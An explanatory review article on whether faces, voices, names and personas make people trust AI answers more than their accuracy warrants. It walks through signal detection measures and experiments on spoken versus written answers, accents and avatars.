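# How faces, voices and personas change how much users trust what AI says

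## What it means to trust an AI answer too much

A conversational AI system answers questions in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce fluent replies, which may be right or wrong. For years, these replies were a few lines of text in a chat window. Developers now also give their systems voices, animated faces, names and personalities. Psychologists, designers and public bodies want to know whether these additions lead people to trust AI answers more than their accuracy warrants.

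A shopper asks an AI system how long she has to return a faulty kettle for a full refund, and it answers thirty days. In one version, the answer appears as text on the screen. In another, text-to-speech software reads it aloud in a synthetic voice. In a third, an animated woman named Maya smiles and speaks it, her lips moving in time with the words. The same model wrote the answer in all three versions, so it is equally likely to be wrong in each. If shoppers believe Maya more readily than the text, the extra belief comes from the presentation.

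Maya's face, voice and name are human-like cues, meaning features of presentation that suggest a person. The word "I" and a warm tone are also cues, so a chat window with no face or voice can still contain many. Her picture is an avatar, a figure that represents the system on screen. Her persona is her whole character, including her name, role and manner of speaking. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) describes a persona as a fictional character that may have an age, a job and a backstory, and uses "personality" only for the stable traits that guide how a system behaves. Warmth is friendliness and empathy in the wording or the voice, and a very warm system can still get its facts wrong. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to the system. Adding a face doesn't guarantee that users will credit the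 system with understanding or goodwill, so an experiment has to measure whether they do.

The shopper can't learn anything about refund law from Maya's smile, but people may respond to it anyway. A link to the shop's terms would at least give the shopper something to check. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that conversational form builds trust on its own, beyond any competence the system has shown, and can mask errors and uncertainty. That argument applies to text as well as faces. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions, sounds sure of itself and expresses sympathy already resembles a person, so an experiment that compares an avatar with "plain text" measures what the avatar adds to an already fairly human baseline.

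### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a user's sense that they can depend on a system. Researchers usually measure it with ratings, such as a score from one to seven for how trustworthy a system is. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, whether they accept it, check it or reject it.

Trust in an answer and reliance on it often differ. A shopper in a hurry may act on an answer they half doubt, while one who finds Maya charming may still look up the shop's terms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat trust as something that guides the intention to rely, while the act itself also depends on time, workload and the wish to avoid risk. An experiment showing that a friendly voice raised trust ratings by half a point therefore does not show that the voice led anyone to believe a false statement.

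Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. The distinction goes back to the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, whose 1997 typology included the misuse and disuse of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues use overreliance more broadly, to include handing over decisions that people should make themselves, such as moral choices or questions about a relationship. Those cases may matter more in the long run, but they are much harder to score because they have no known right answer. The experimental evidence on faces and voices mostly concerns questions that do have one.

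Calibrated trust lies between trusting too much and trusting too little, and it rises and falls with the system's actual accuracy. A calibrated user relies more on a system that is right 95% of the time than on one that is right 60% of the time, and is more cautious with the kinds of questions the system often gets wrong.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that a person could check. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases and carried on in the rest. This measures how often users visibly accept answers, but not how often they rely on them too much. The answers were not graded for accuracy, so a user who carried on may have accepted a correct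 one. The user may also have checked the answer elsewhere, which the chat logs would not show.

### The acceptance test

To test whether a cue makes people believe an AI too much, an experimenter needs to compare how users treat the same answers, some known to be right and others known to be wrong, with and without the cue. In each condition, the hit rate (H) is the percentage of right answers that users accept, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the percentage of wrong answers that they accept. F measures overreliance, and 100% − H, the percentage of right answers that users reject, measures underreliance.

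Either number alone can mislead. If users accept more wrong answers from Maya than from text, her face may be distracting them, making it harder to tell good answers from bad. Or they may have become more willing to accept any answer, good or bad. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying yes-or-no judgements, separates them. Imagine that every answer gives the user some feeling of how right it looks. Right answers look more right on average, but the two kinds overlap. Plotted on a graph, the feelings that wrong answers produce form one bell curve, and the feelings that right answers produce form another a little further along. The user draws a line somewhere and accepts whatever falls beyond it. H and F then depend on how far apart the curves sit and on where the user draws the line. Two formulas recover these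 quantities from the percentages:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the curves. When d' is zero, the user accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Bias, c, is the position of the line. The user leans towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive.

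*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, on subjects ranging from skin lesions and colonoscopy videos to deepfakes, news headlines and the likelihood of rearrest. When their own judgement conflicted with the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly +0.63, which means that people could barely tell good advice from bad and had a marked tendency to keep their own view. In 21% of all decisions, the AI was right and the person disagreed with it. People rejected the advice in about two-thirds of those cases, so they got about 14 in every 100 decisions wrong by rejecting correct advice. They switched to wrong advice in fewer than 3 in every 100.

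That result counts against the assumption that people believe machines too easily. If users start out too reluctant to take advice, a cue that makes them more willing to accept it could help. But the result doesn't apply directly to Maya. Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person had first reached a different answer, or in which an unaided comparison group suggested that they would have. That restriction makes sense, because a shopper who already thought the answer was thirty days isn't relying on advice by agreeing with it. But people who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own. Rates that count every answer will usually be higher than rates that count only disagreements, so the two shouldn't be compared.

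The test also has practical limits. Many experiments plant only one or two errors per person, and a user who accepts both has an F of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out a way of scoring tests of AI-assisted work, uses the usual correction. It adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so two out of two becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. With so few errors, the estimate for any one person is rough, and only averages over many people or items mean much. An experiment that shows users only wrong answers has a worse problem, because it measures F but not H and so can't show whether a cue damaged people's judgement or only made them more agreeable. If a test penalises accepted errors but not rejected truths, someone who rejects every answer also gets the best possible score.

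### A worked example

The numbers below are invented but plausible. In this example, users accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the answers come as plain text, and more of both when an avatar speaks them.

| | Plain text | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 55% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.095 | 1.049 |
| Bias (c) | −0.294 | −0.650 |
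| Mistakes if 90% of answers are right | 22% | 16.3% |
| Mistakes if 50% of answers are right | 30% | 33.5% |

The avatar shifted users' bias considerably towards acceptance, but they can still tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. Discrimination fell only slightly, from about 1.10 to about 1.05. Looking only at F would miss this and show just the rise in acceptance of false answers from 40% to 55%, which sounds alarming.

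Whether that shift hurts depends on how often the system is right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, users reading plain text reject 18 right answers and accept 4 wrong ones, for a total of 22 mistakes. With the avatar, they reject 10.8 and accept 5.5, for a total of 16.3. If only 50 answers are right, users make 30 mistakes with plain text (10 right answers rejected and 20 wrong ones accepted) and 33.5 with the avatar (6 and 27.5). At these acceptance rates, the avatar reduces total mistakes only when the system's accuracy is above about 65%.

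That arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. For every hundred answers at 90% accuracy, the avatar leads users to reject 7.2 fewer right ones but accept 1.5 more wrong ones. The first figure is 4.8 times the second, so if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the avatar does net harm even though users make fewer mistakes. For the kettle, rejecting a right answer might mean a phone call to the shop, and accepting a wrong one might mean replacing the kettle. For a question about the dose of a child's medicine, accepting a wrong answer could be thousands of times as bad as rejecting a right one.

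Signal detection theory has a general rule for where a user ought to draw the line. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states it for a person hunting for errors. For a person deciding whether to accept an answer, the rule turns round and becomes:

threshold = (share of answers that are wrong ÷ share that are right) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

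The user should accept an answer when its appearance favours "right" over "wrong" by more than this threshold. If the AI is 90% accurate and accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold is one ninth, so the user should reject an answer only if it looks at least nine times more typical of wrong answers than of right ones. Accepting nearly everything is a good policy in this case. A user who accepted every answer unread would make 10 mistakes in a hundred, fewer than either group in the table. If accepting a wrong answer is twenty times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises above two. Overreliance, in this view, means using a threshold that is too low for the stakes.

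The calculation also shows why fewer mistakes wouldn't be enough to justify using the avatar. When the system is right 90% of the time, the avatar helps because users of plain text happened to be too suspicious, and the avatar makes them more willing to accept answers. With a system that is right half the time, the same face has the same effect on users, but it does harm. Well-calibrated users would adjust how readily they accept answers when accuracy changed, but these users did so when a picture appeared.

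### Why a face or a voice might change belief

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to, an idea called Computers Are Social Actors. Nass and Byron Reeves argued that this is because, for nearly all of human history, anything that praised, asked or answered was a living creature, usually a person, and the brain's quick social reactions have had no time to adjust. On this view, people don't have to believe that a computer has feelings to react to it socially. The reaction comes first, and suspending it takes effort. *Talking body*, a paper on the bodies and voices of artificial agents, reviews this work and lists several such reactions: people viewed a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender norms to machines.

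One of the founding experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. Participants worked with a computer tutor and then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. With ten people per condition, those who answered on the same machine rated the tutor more kindly (5.6 versus 4.5 on a ten-point index), much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure as closely as possible with 132 participants, and both groups averaged 5.7.

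That study had a far larger sample and found no effect, which counts heavily against the claim that the reaction is automatic and permanent. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. Alternatively, people in 2022 may have assumed that networked computers share everything, and so been polite in both rooms. Chatbot researchers have taken up the novelty explanation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory may still apply to language models because they are still emerging and give off far richer social cues than a 1990s desktop did. The first reason gets weaker each year as people get used to chatbots.

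If Nass was right about Maya, users should accept more of what she tells them, whether or not it is true. As in the worked example, H and F should rise together, c should fall, and d' should stay about the same. Telling users that Maya is an AI should also make little difference, since they already know it. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* makes a milder claim, that disclosure leaves the cues in place but may change how people interpret them. The argument has a gap, however, because people can be polite to a tutor without believing what it tells them. The politeness result, if it holds for talking faces at all, is mainly a warning about method, because users who rate Maya while she appears to look at them may rate her more favorably out of politeness.

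S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media psychology at Penn State, described the machine heuristic in *The MAIN Model*, a 2008 chapter on how people judge what they read online. The heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective. The chapter cites an experiment in which participants rated identical news stories higher in quality when they believed that a computer, rather than editors, had selected them. Sundar argued that an interface with a human look should weaken the shortcut and make the system seem less objective. By this reasoning, Maya's face should make the answer to a factual question like the refund deadline seem somewhat less authoritative, whereas Nass's theory implies the reverse.

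A later experiment by Jinyoung Kim and Sundar gives the idea some support. They asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, either human or machine, which then asked for their credit card details. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, people who believed machines were superior were more willing to give the details to the machine, while the type of agent made no difference to everyone else. The experiment recorded what people said they would do, and it concerned privacy, where a machine has the advantage of not gossiping, so it doesn't show whether people would also be more likely to believe a machine's answers.

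The shortcut also has a negative side, because people think of machines as rigid and unable to judge a person's feelings or circumstances. A human-like cue that weakens this belief should raise trust, especially when a question calls for judgement. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar report that conversational cues raised trust by keeping the negative belief from coming to mind. So the same smile might lower confidence in Maya's arithmetic but raise confidence in her advice about a difficult landlord. A researcher has to know what the user already believes about machines to predict which will happen. *Machine heuristic* (2024) measures these beliefs with a seven-item questionnaire, based on three surveys with a total of 1,129 people. The surveys found both positive and negative stereotypes of machines, including "expert", "efficient" and "fair" as well as "rigid" and "superfluous".

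Recent work suggests that users' positive beliefs about machines matter more than whether a source is labelled human or AI. In an experiment with 291 American adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust in a fact-checker depended on how strongly the interface evoked those beliefs. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who held the machine heuristic strongly gave higher ratings for credibility and accuracy, but the source made no significant difference across the whole sample. It made a difference only among the strong believers, in a post hoc analysis that needs replication. If people no longer trust an answer much more because it comes from a machine, an avatar can take away less of that extra trust. The tweet experiment may not apply directly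 to talking faces, though, because it varied who was speaking rather than how a known machine looked and sounded.

*The MAIN Model* describes several other shortcuts, which can raise or lower trust. People may trust a voice or a video because it resembles the real world more than print does, or trust a layout because it looks like a newspaper. Flashy features may impress them or seem to lack substance. They may trust an on-screen agent presented as a specialist as they would an expert. This range reflects how much people vary, but it also weakens the theory, because almost any result will fit one of the shortcuts after the fact. An experiment supports the machine heuristic only if it measures people's belief about machines and shows that this belief explains the change in trust.

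In both Nass's theory and Sundar's, trust moves steadily in one direction as a designer makes a system more human-like. The roboticist Masahiro Mori disagreed. Mori (2012), in *The Uncanny Valley*, the authorised translation of an essay more than forty years old, proposed that people warm to robots as they become more human-like until the resemblance is close but imperfect, when empathy turns abruptly to revulsion. (The English phrase came later, in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, as Kageki (2012) notes in *An Uncanny Mind*.) Mori also thought that movement makes the effect stronger, which matters for faces that talk. The resulting design advice is to stop before the resemblance becomes that close. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, reads the essay as saying that only robots that are somewhat human in form but still recognisably robots win affection without the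 risk of seeming eerie.

On this view, users should trust a cartoon Maya more than a nearly photographic one, and they should trust the nearly photographic one less once she starts to speak. A comparison between "an avatar" and "no avatar" could therefore come out either way, depending on which avatar the researchers used. However, Mori was writing about affection for robots, and applying his idea to belief takes an extra assumption, because a shopper can find a face creepy and still believe what it says about kettles.

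The remaining explanation is what researchers call expectation violation. A system that looks and talks like a competent person leads users to expect a competent person's answers, so an error disappoints them more than the same error in plain text would. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) similarly argues that cues that suggest thought, such as displays of reasoning or empathy, backfire when a system shows more depth than the task needs, whereas statements of uncertainty help keep expectations in check. Sundar's chapter raised the same concern, that impressive technology may lead users to expect more than the content delivers.

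At first, an avatar should make users more likely to accept the AI's answers, as Nass would expect. After users catch an error, their acceptance should fall further than it does for text. It may fall for right answers as well as wrong ones, which would turn overreliance into underreliance. An experiment can't detect these changes if it shows each person only one answer or if participants never find out which answers were false.

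## Rating experiments on voice: are spoken answers believed more?

In an early experiment on voice and trust, Waytz, Heafner and Epley's *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some sat in a self-driving car, and some sat in a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. People trusted Iris most and the ordinary car least. When the simulator staged an accident, people in the Iris group had calmer heart rates and blamed the car less, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*. Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that General Motors paid for the research because carmakers wanted to know whether people would hand over the driving.

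The car experiment can't isolate the effect of the voice. Waytz, writing in Slate (2014), credits the name, voice and gender together. Trusting a car to steer is also different from believing a statement. To test whether a voice makes statements more believable, researchers need to keep the words the same and vary only whether people hear or read them.

### The same answers with and without a voice

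*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the effect of voice with 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. Each participant put twenty ready-made questions to what looked like a language model, four each on medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. They clicked a button, watched three dots for a moment and got a prepared answer. About half only read the answers, while the others read them as a synthetic female voice spoke the same words. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", which made four groups.

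After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and how human-like the system was overall. The voice raised the ratings of accuracy and human-likeness. It made no detectable difference to overall trustworthiness, perceived risk or the intention to check.

Accuracy ratings were only slightly higher with the voice. Based on the published coefficients, a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate" about 38% of the time with the voice and 33% without it. The effect was about half its average size for answers about medication, where a false belief could do the most harm.

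The published statistics also overstate how certain this result is. The reported standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, is 0.004 for the effect of the voice on accuracy ratings, but 0.03 and 0.04 for the same people's ratings of risk and intention to check. The larger figures are far more plausible, because each participant was in only one voice condition, so twenty ratings from one person are not twenty separate tests of the voice. With a standard error of about 0.03, the effect is still roughly three standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence but much weaker than the 23 standard errors in the paper.

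The lack of an effect on perceived risk means little, because participants were rating how bad it would be if the answer were wrong. A wrong answer about stroke symptoms is equally dangerous in print and in speech. Participants believed individual spoken answers slightly more, but they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall. Those who saw the system as more human-like did rate it as more trustworthy, but the human-likeness questionnaire included a scale from "incompetent" to "competent", so the two measures partly overlap.

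These results don't show overreliance. A follow-up paper, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), notes that all the answers were accurate to the best of the researchers' knowledge. Participants who gave higher accuracy ratings were therefore closer to the truth. In the terms of the acceptance test, the experiment is weak evidence of a higher hit rate (H) and no evidence about the false-alarm rate (F). Participants also didn't have to accept or reject any of the answers.

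In a follow-up, Cohn and colleagues compared four generations among 1,485 of the original participants. Because it reused data from the first experiment, the follow-up is not a replication. The voice raised accuracy ratings by a similar amount in every age group. Gen Z participants, aged 18 to 26, rated the system lower than average for human-likeness, trustworthiness and accuracy. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, rated the system as more human-like than average but its answers as less accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing a machine as human leads directly to believing it. Older participants were more inclined to check answers about health and medication, and less inclined to check answers about cooking and travel.

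### The word "I"

Many chatbots call themselves "I", and the 2024 experiment tested whether that word alone makes people believe them more. Averaged over all topics, it didn't. For medication, "I" made answers seem more accurate and less risky, while for careers it made them seem less accurate and more risky. *Believing Anthropomorphism* tentatively explains this by suggesting that "I" sounds like an expert on medication but like someone giving opinions on careers. It advises designers to consider alternatives to the word.

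The evidence for that advice is weak. The standard errors for these effects look too small, and with more realistic ones, the two shifts in accuracy ratings are only two to three standard errors from zero. That isn't much when an effect could have turned up across five topics and three kinds of rating. In their smaller sample, Cohn and colleagues found no effect of "I" on accuracy ratings.

However, the word had little chance to influence participants, because it appeared in an opening line that they saw twenty times and may have stopped reading. A chatbot that says "I understand" and "I'd suggest" throughout a long conversation might have more influence.

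### Wrong answers, read and heard

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two experiments, with 399 and 398 people in Germany, on whether a voice makes errors more believable. The researchers told participants that they would see or hear results from a new product called Yoursearch. One group read six answers laid out like search results, and the other heard Amazon's Alexa speak the same words. Three answers were accurate, including one on how to stop a nosebleed. The other three contained errors, such as advice to feed a wolf. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

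| Average credibility (1 to 7) | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| First experiment, false answers | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second experiment, accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Second experiment, false answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In both experiments, listeners rated false answers about 0.3 points higher than readers did. They rated accurate answers no higher in the first experiment and 0.1 points higher in the second. Listeners therefore distinguished true from false answers less well than readers did. Dividing the gap between the ratings of accurate and false answers by the spread of the ratings gives a rough counterpart to d', the measure of discrimination. This figure was 0.51 for readers and 0.28 for listeners in the first experiment, and 0.47 and 0.33 in the second.

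Believing more false answers and no more true ones can only add to users' mistakes, whereas the avatar in the worked example could reduce them when the system was usually right. The result also doesn't fit Nass's theory very well, since a social reaction to a voice should raise belief in accurate answers too.

The effects are small, however, and even readers rated the false answers above 5 out of 7, so most of the misplaced belief was there without any voice. Gaiser and Utz also used different questions for the accurate and the false answers, so the questions may explain some of the gap in ratings. This doesn't affect the comparison between readers and listeners, because both groups got the same six items.

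Smart speakers often leave out where an answer came from, so the experiments also varied the source. Some answers named a reputable website, some named a doubtful one and some named none. In both experiments, listeners found answers without a source as credible as answers from a reputable website (5.79 and 5.80 in the first experiment). Readers in the first experiment rated answers without a source lower (5.37, compared with 5.65 for a reputable one). In the second experiment, readers did not, so the difference between readers and listeners was not significant.

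*Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, an older audit of Alexa's news answers, found problems with the credibility of its sources and how it disclosed them. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from IWM, the Tübingen research institute where Gaiser worked, reports that smart speaker users rarely question the answers they get.

### Is it the voice, or the inability to reread?

Listeners can't look back at the previous line when something seems odd, as readers can, so they have to remember it. They may therefore believe more errors because they notice fewer. If so, a flat robotic voice would mislead them as much as a charming one. Utz, in *Hearing or Reading*, gives the example of an answer that lists the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then states that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. Utz thinks that speech makes such contradictions harder to catch,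 and that a human-like voice also makes the exchange feel like a conversation, in which people assume they are hearing the truth.

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these processes by adding a third format. British participants (556 in one experiment and 666 in another) read a static page that looked like Wikipedia, watched a video of Alexa answering aloud, or watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing its answer. The typed answer resembles a conversation, but the words stay on the screen.

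Half of the answers each person saw or heard contained two to four errors. Some were factual mistakes, and others were contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. For each topic, some people got an accurate version and others got a flawed one, so the questions themselves could not create the gap. People should judge the typed answers as well as they judge the static page if rereading is all that matters, or do as badly as they do with Alexa if only the conversational style matters.

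In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from flawed ones with Alexa than with the static page. The results for typed chat differed between experiments. In the first, people did better with typed chat than with Alexa and about as well as with the static page, which favours the rereading explanation. In the second, they did worse than with the static page and about as badly as with Alexa, which favours the conversational explanation. Anderl and colleagues conclude that both processes operate, with typed chat somewhere between the other two. That is a reasonable reading, but the effects are small. The combination of format and accuracy accounted for only 2 or 3% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

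Typed chat is also an imperfect control. The words appear at the machine's pace, so a viewer can't skim ahead, go back or compare sentences as freely as on a static page. This pacing, rather than a sense of talking to someone, may have caused part of the damage in the second experiment.

Participants reported about the same mental effort in all three formats, which doesn't suggest that they listened lazily. They found Alexa harder to follow than the text, which usually makes a message less credible, yet they rated Alexa's answers as more credible than the static page. They also felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched Alexa (3.41 out of 7 in the first experiment) than when they read the page (2.49). The typed chat scored at least as high, at 3.72, so a system can give this impression without a voice.

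Neither Gaiser and Utz nor Anderl and colleagues asked people to point out the errors. Utz writes that people recognised contradictions less often in speech, but the evidence is credibility ratings. Some listeners may have missed the contradiction about appendicitis, and others may have noticed it without lowering their ratings. A transcript would help listeners who missed the contradiction more than those who noticed it.

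Some of the evidence is hard to explain by rereading. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, the listeners also had the full text in front of them, and both groups waited equally long before they could rate an answer. The voice still raised accuracy ratings, even though the answers contained no known errors for listeners to miss. Hearing the words while reading them might have made them easier to take in, which would be an effect of speech but not of the voice sounding human.

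Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, tested written text without a voice. They showed 405 people four health texts in Polish, either as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The texts were still images, so participants could reread them. On a five-point scale, true texts scored about the same in each format. False texts, one of which promoted urine therapy, scored 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post.

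Frequent users of language models were no more or less misled by the ChatGPT version than people who rarely used them. The high score for the forum suggests that the conversational layout mattered more than the AI. But the forum page also showed a username that hinted at medical expertise, the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and there were only two false texts. The experiment shows that a change of format can weaken people's judgement even when they can reread the text, but it doesn't show which part of the format is responsible.

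A voice assistant that displays a transcript would therefore probably reduce the extra belief in errors but not eliminate it. A more direct test would show readers text that disappears line by line and let listeners replay the audio. If rereading is the main cause, listeners should do better than readers. Gaiser and Utz suggest that smart speakers could always name their source and warn users when sources disagree. In a thesis, Gaiser also considers tools for checking an answer but warns, in a passage quoted by IWM, that these work only if people use them.

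So far, there is little sign that a voice changes how often people check. It didn't affect the intention to check in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. In the experiments by Anderl and colleagues, about 7% of participants admitted that they had looked the answers up online, and the format made no difference to that either. (The researchers then excluded these people from the analysis.)

Answers to general questions about trust are also a poor guide to what people believe when a machine speaks. Anderl and colleagues' participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, but then rated the encyclopedia pages less credible than Alexa's answers. In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, people rated the smart speaker as a more credible product than the search engine, but in the second the difference was smaller and no longer significant. People gave individual spoken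 answers higher ratings in both experiments.

### Which voice

A voice's accent can also affect how people judge spoken answers. In one experiment, 199 American students heard search answers in American or British synthetic accents, once each, and could not replay them. On a 100-point scale, they rated accurate statements 12 points more accurate than flawed ones in the American accent, but only 8 points more accurate in the British one. Rereading can't explain this difference, because students couldn't reread the answers in either accent. The difference appeared only when students rated accuracy, not when they rated how believable or authentic the statements were.

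Students who rarely or never used voice assistants also rated the British-accented statements nearly 4 points more accurate overall, but students who used assistants at least monthly showed no such preference. This fits Heyselaar's suggestion that people react socially to a machine mainly while it is new to them, although frequent users may differ in many other ways.

A voice's personality can matter too. Eugene Cho Snyder of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, with Sundar and other colleagues, played misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines to 401 people, varying the voice's pitch, speed and volume to make it sound extroverted or introverted. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports that people were less easily misled by a voice with a personality like their own, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Of the 108 unvaccinated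 participants, 41 said afterwards that they would get vaccinated, and 25 of those had heard a voice that matched their personality. Those 25 were half of the unvaccinated people with a matching voice, which implies that about 28% of the other unvaccinated participants said they would get vaccinated.

Sundar suggests that people listen more carefully to a voice like their own and so notice the attempt to persuade them. This explanation came after the surprising result, which rests on about fifty people in each group and on what they said they intended to do, which they may not have done. Sundar called for a replication before anyone applies the finding. Until then, it is mainly a reason not to assume that a more appealing voice always makes falsehoods more persuasive.

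University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that human-like voice qualities made assistants more enjoyable, and that this enjoyment reduced both the security risk people perceived and their intention to stop using the product. But people may well feel safer with a pleasant device and still doubt its answers. Enjoyment also can't explain why Anderl and colleagues' participants believed Alexa, because they rated it the least enjoyable of the three formats in both experiments.

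How clear a voice sounds may affect trust more than how charming it is. According to the University of Southern California, the psychologists Schwarz and Newman found that poor sound quality makes recorded speakers less credible, because anything that makes speech harder to follow makes the information seem less true. If the same applies to synthetic speech, AI voices should become more credible as they become clearer, even if they don't sound more human.

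The speech in these experiments was scripted, and participants could not talk back. Current voice systems hold conversations, and their designers tune pitch, rhythm and pauses. Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, argues in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) that the more lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate what the system can do. The argument is based on a review of earlier research and real-world cases, so it is better evidence of a general tendency than of the size of the effect with today's voices.

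The harm from this extra belief depends on whether spoken answers are as accurate as written ones. If a company used a faster but weaker model for speech, its users would get more errors in the format in which they are worst at judging them. Live conversation could also change the results in either direction. It gives a voice many more chances to seem human, but it also lets a listener interrupt and ask "did you just say that most patients don't have these symptoms?", which partly makes up for not being able to reread the line above.

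## Rating experiments on faces and avatars

A company that wants Maya to answer its customers must decide whether to give her a face or have her reply as text or a voice. If she has a face, it could look like a photograph or a cartoon. She could also replace a human presenter whom the company would otherwise have to film. Researchers have tested all of these choices with ratings, but a result about one is weak evidence about the others. Viewers who trust a realistic avatar more than a cartoon may still trust plain text more than either.

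### A face or no face

In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) asked undergraduates to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope. A system called SAM gave advice on each of 96 images. The students accepted the advice or overrode it, and then learned the right answer. SAM was always right in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog, which made it right half the time overall. Of the 93 students in the final analysis, some saw SAM as a humanoid robot and the others as a camera lens in the style of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both versions had the same name and a man's voice, so only the picture differed.

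The picture made no visible difference. Trust ratings averaged 4.93 in both groups, and d', which measures how well students told good advice from bad, was 3.06 with the robot and 2.87 with the lens. On both measures, the data were about four times as likely if the face had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. Carter and colleagues did not measure bias, however, so the face may still have made students slightly more willing to accept SAM's advice, good or bad.

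Students rated SAM no more human-like with the robot picture than with the lens (1.46 and 1.56), contrary to the paper's abstract. The face may therefore not have made SAM seem more human, in which case the experiment can't show what happens when a face does. In a follow-up, 17 people rated both pictures and found the robot far more human-like. Carter and colleagues infer that people need something to compare a face with before it affects their ratings. That may be true, but a shopper who talks to Maya has no lens to compare her with.

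SAM's voice had a much larger effect. One group of students heard a monotone, a second heard a voice that rose and fell at random, and a third heard a voice that rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the advice was wrong. The third group had a d' of 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random voice. The random voice seemed more human than the monotone but didn't help students, so the benefit came from the information in the rising tone.

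This is weaker evidence for expressive voices than it seems, because the rising tone marked exactly when SAM was wrong and the students had practised recognising it beforehand. A real system that sounded doubtful at the wrong moments could do harm. The trust ratings also reflected little of the benefit. The informative voice more than doubled students' d', but they rated it 5.39 and the random one 4.90, with negligible evidence that the ratings differed.

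Carter and colleagues designed the experiment to test the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), a theory that people trust a machine when they can predict its failures. According to HATEM, a face may raise expectations at first, but experience soon corrects them. The students filled in the trust questionnaire only after SAM had made 48 mistakes in front of them, so any early advantage for the face could have disappeared by then. Someone who asks Maya one question about a kettle doesn't have that experience to correct their expectations.

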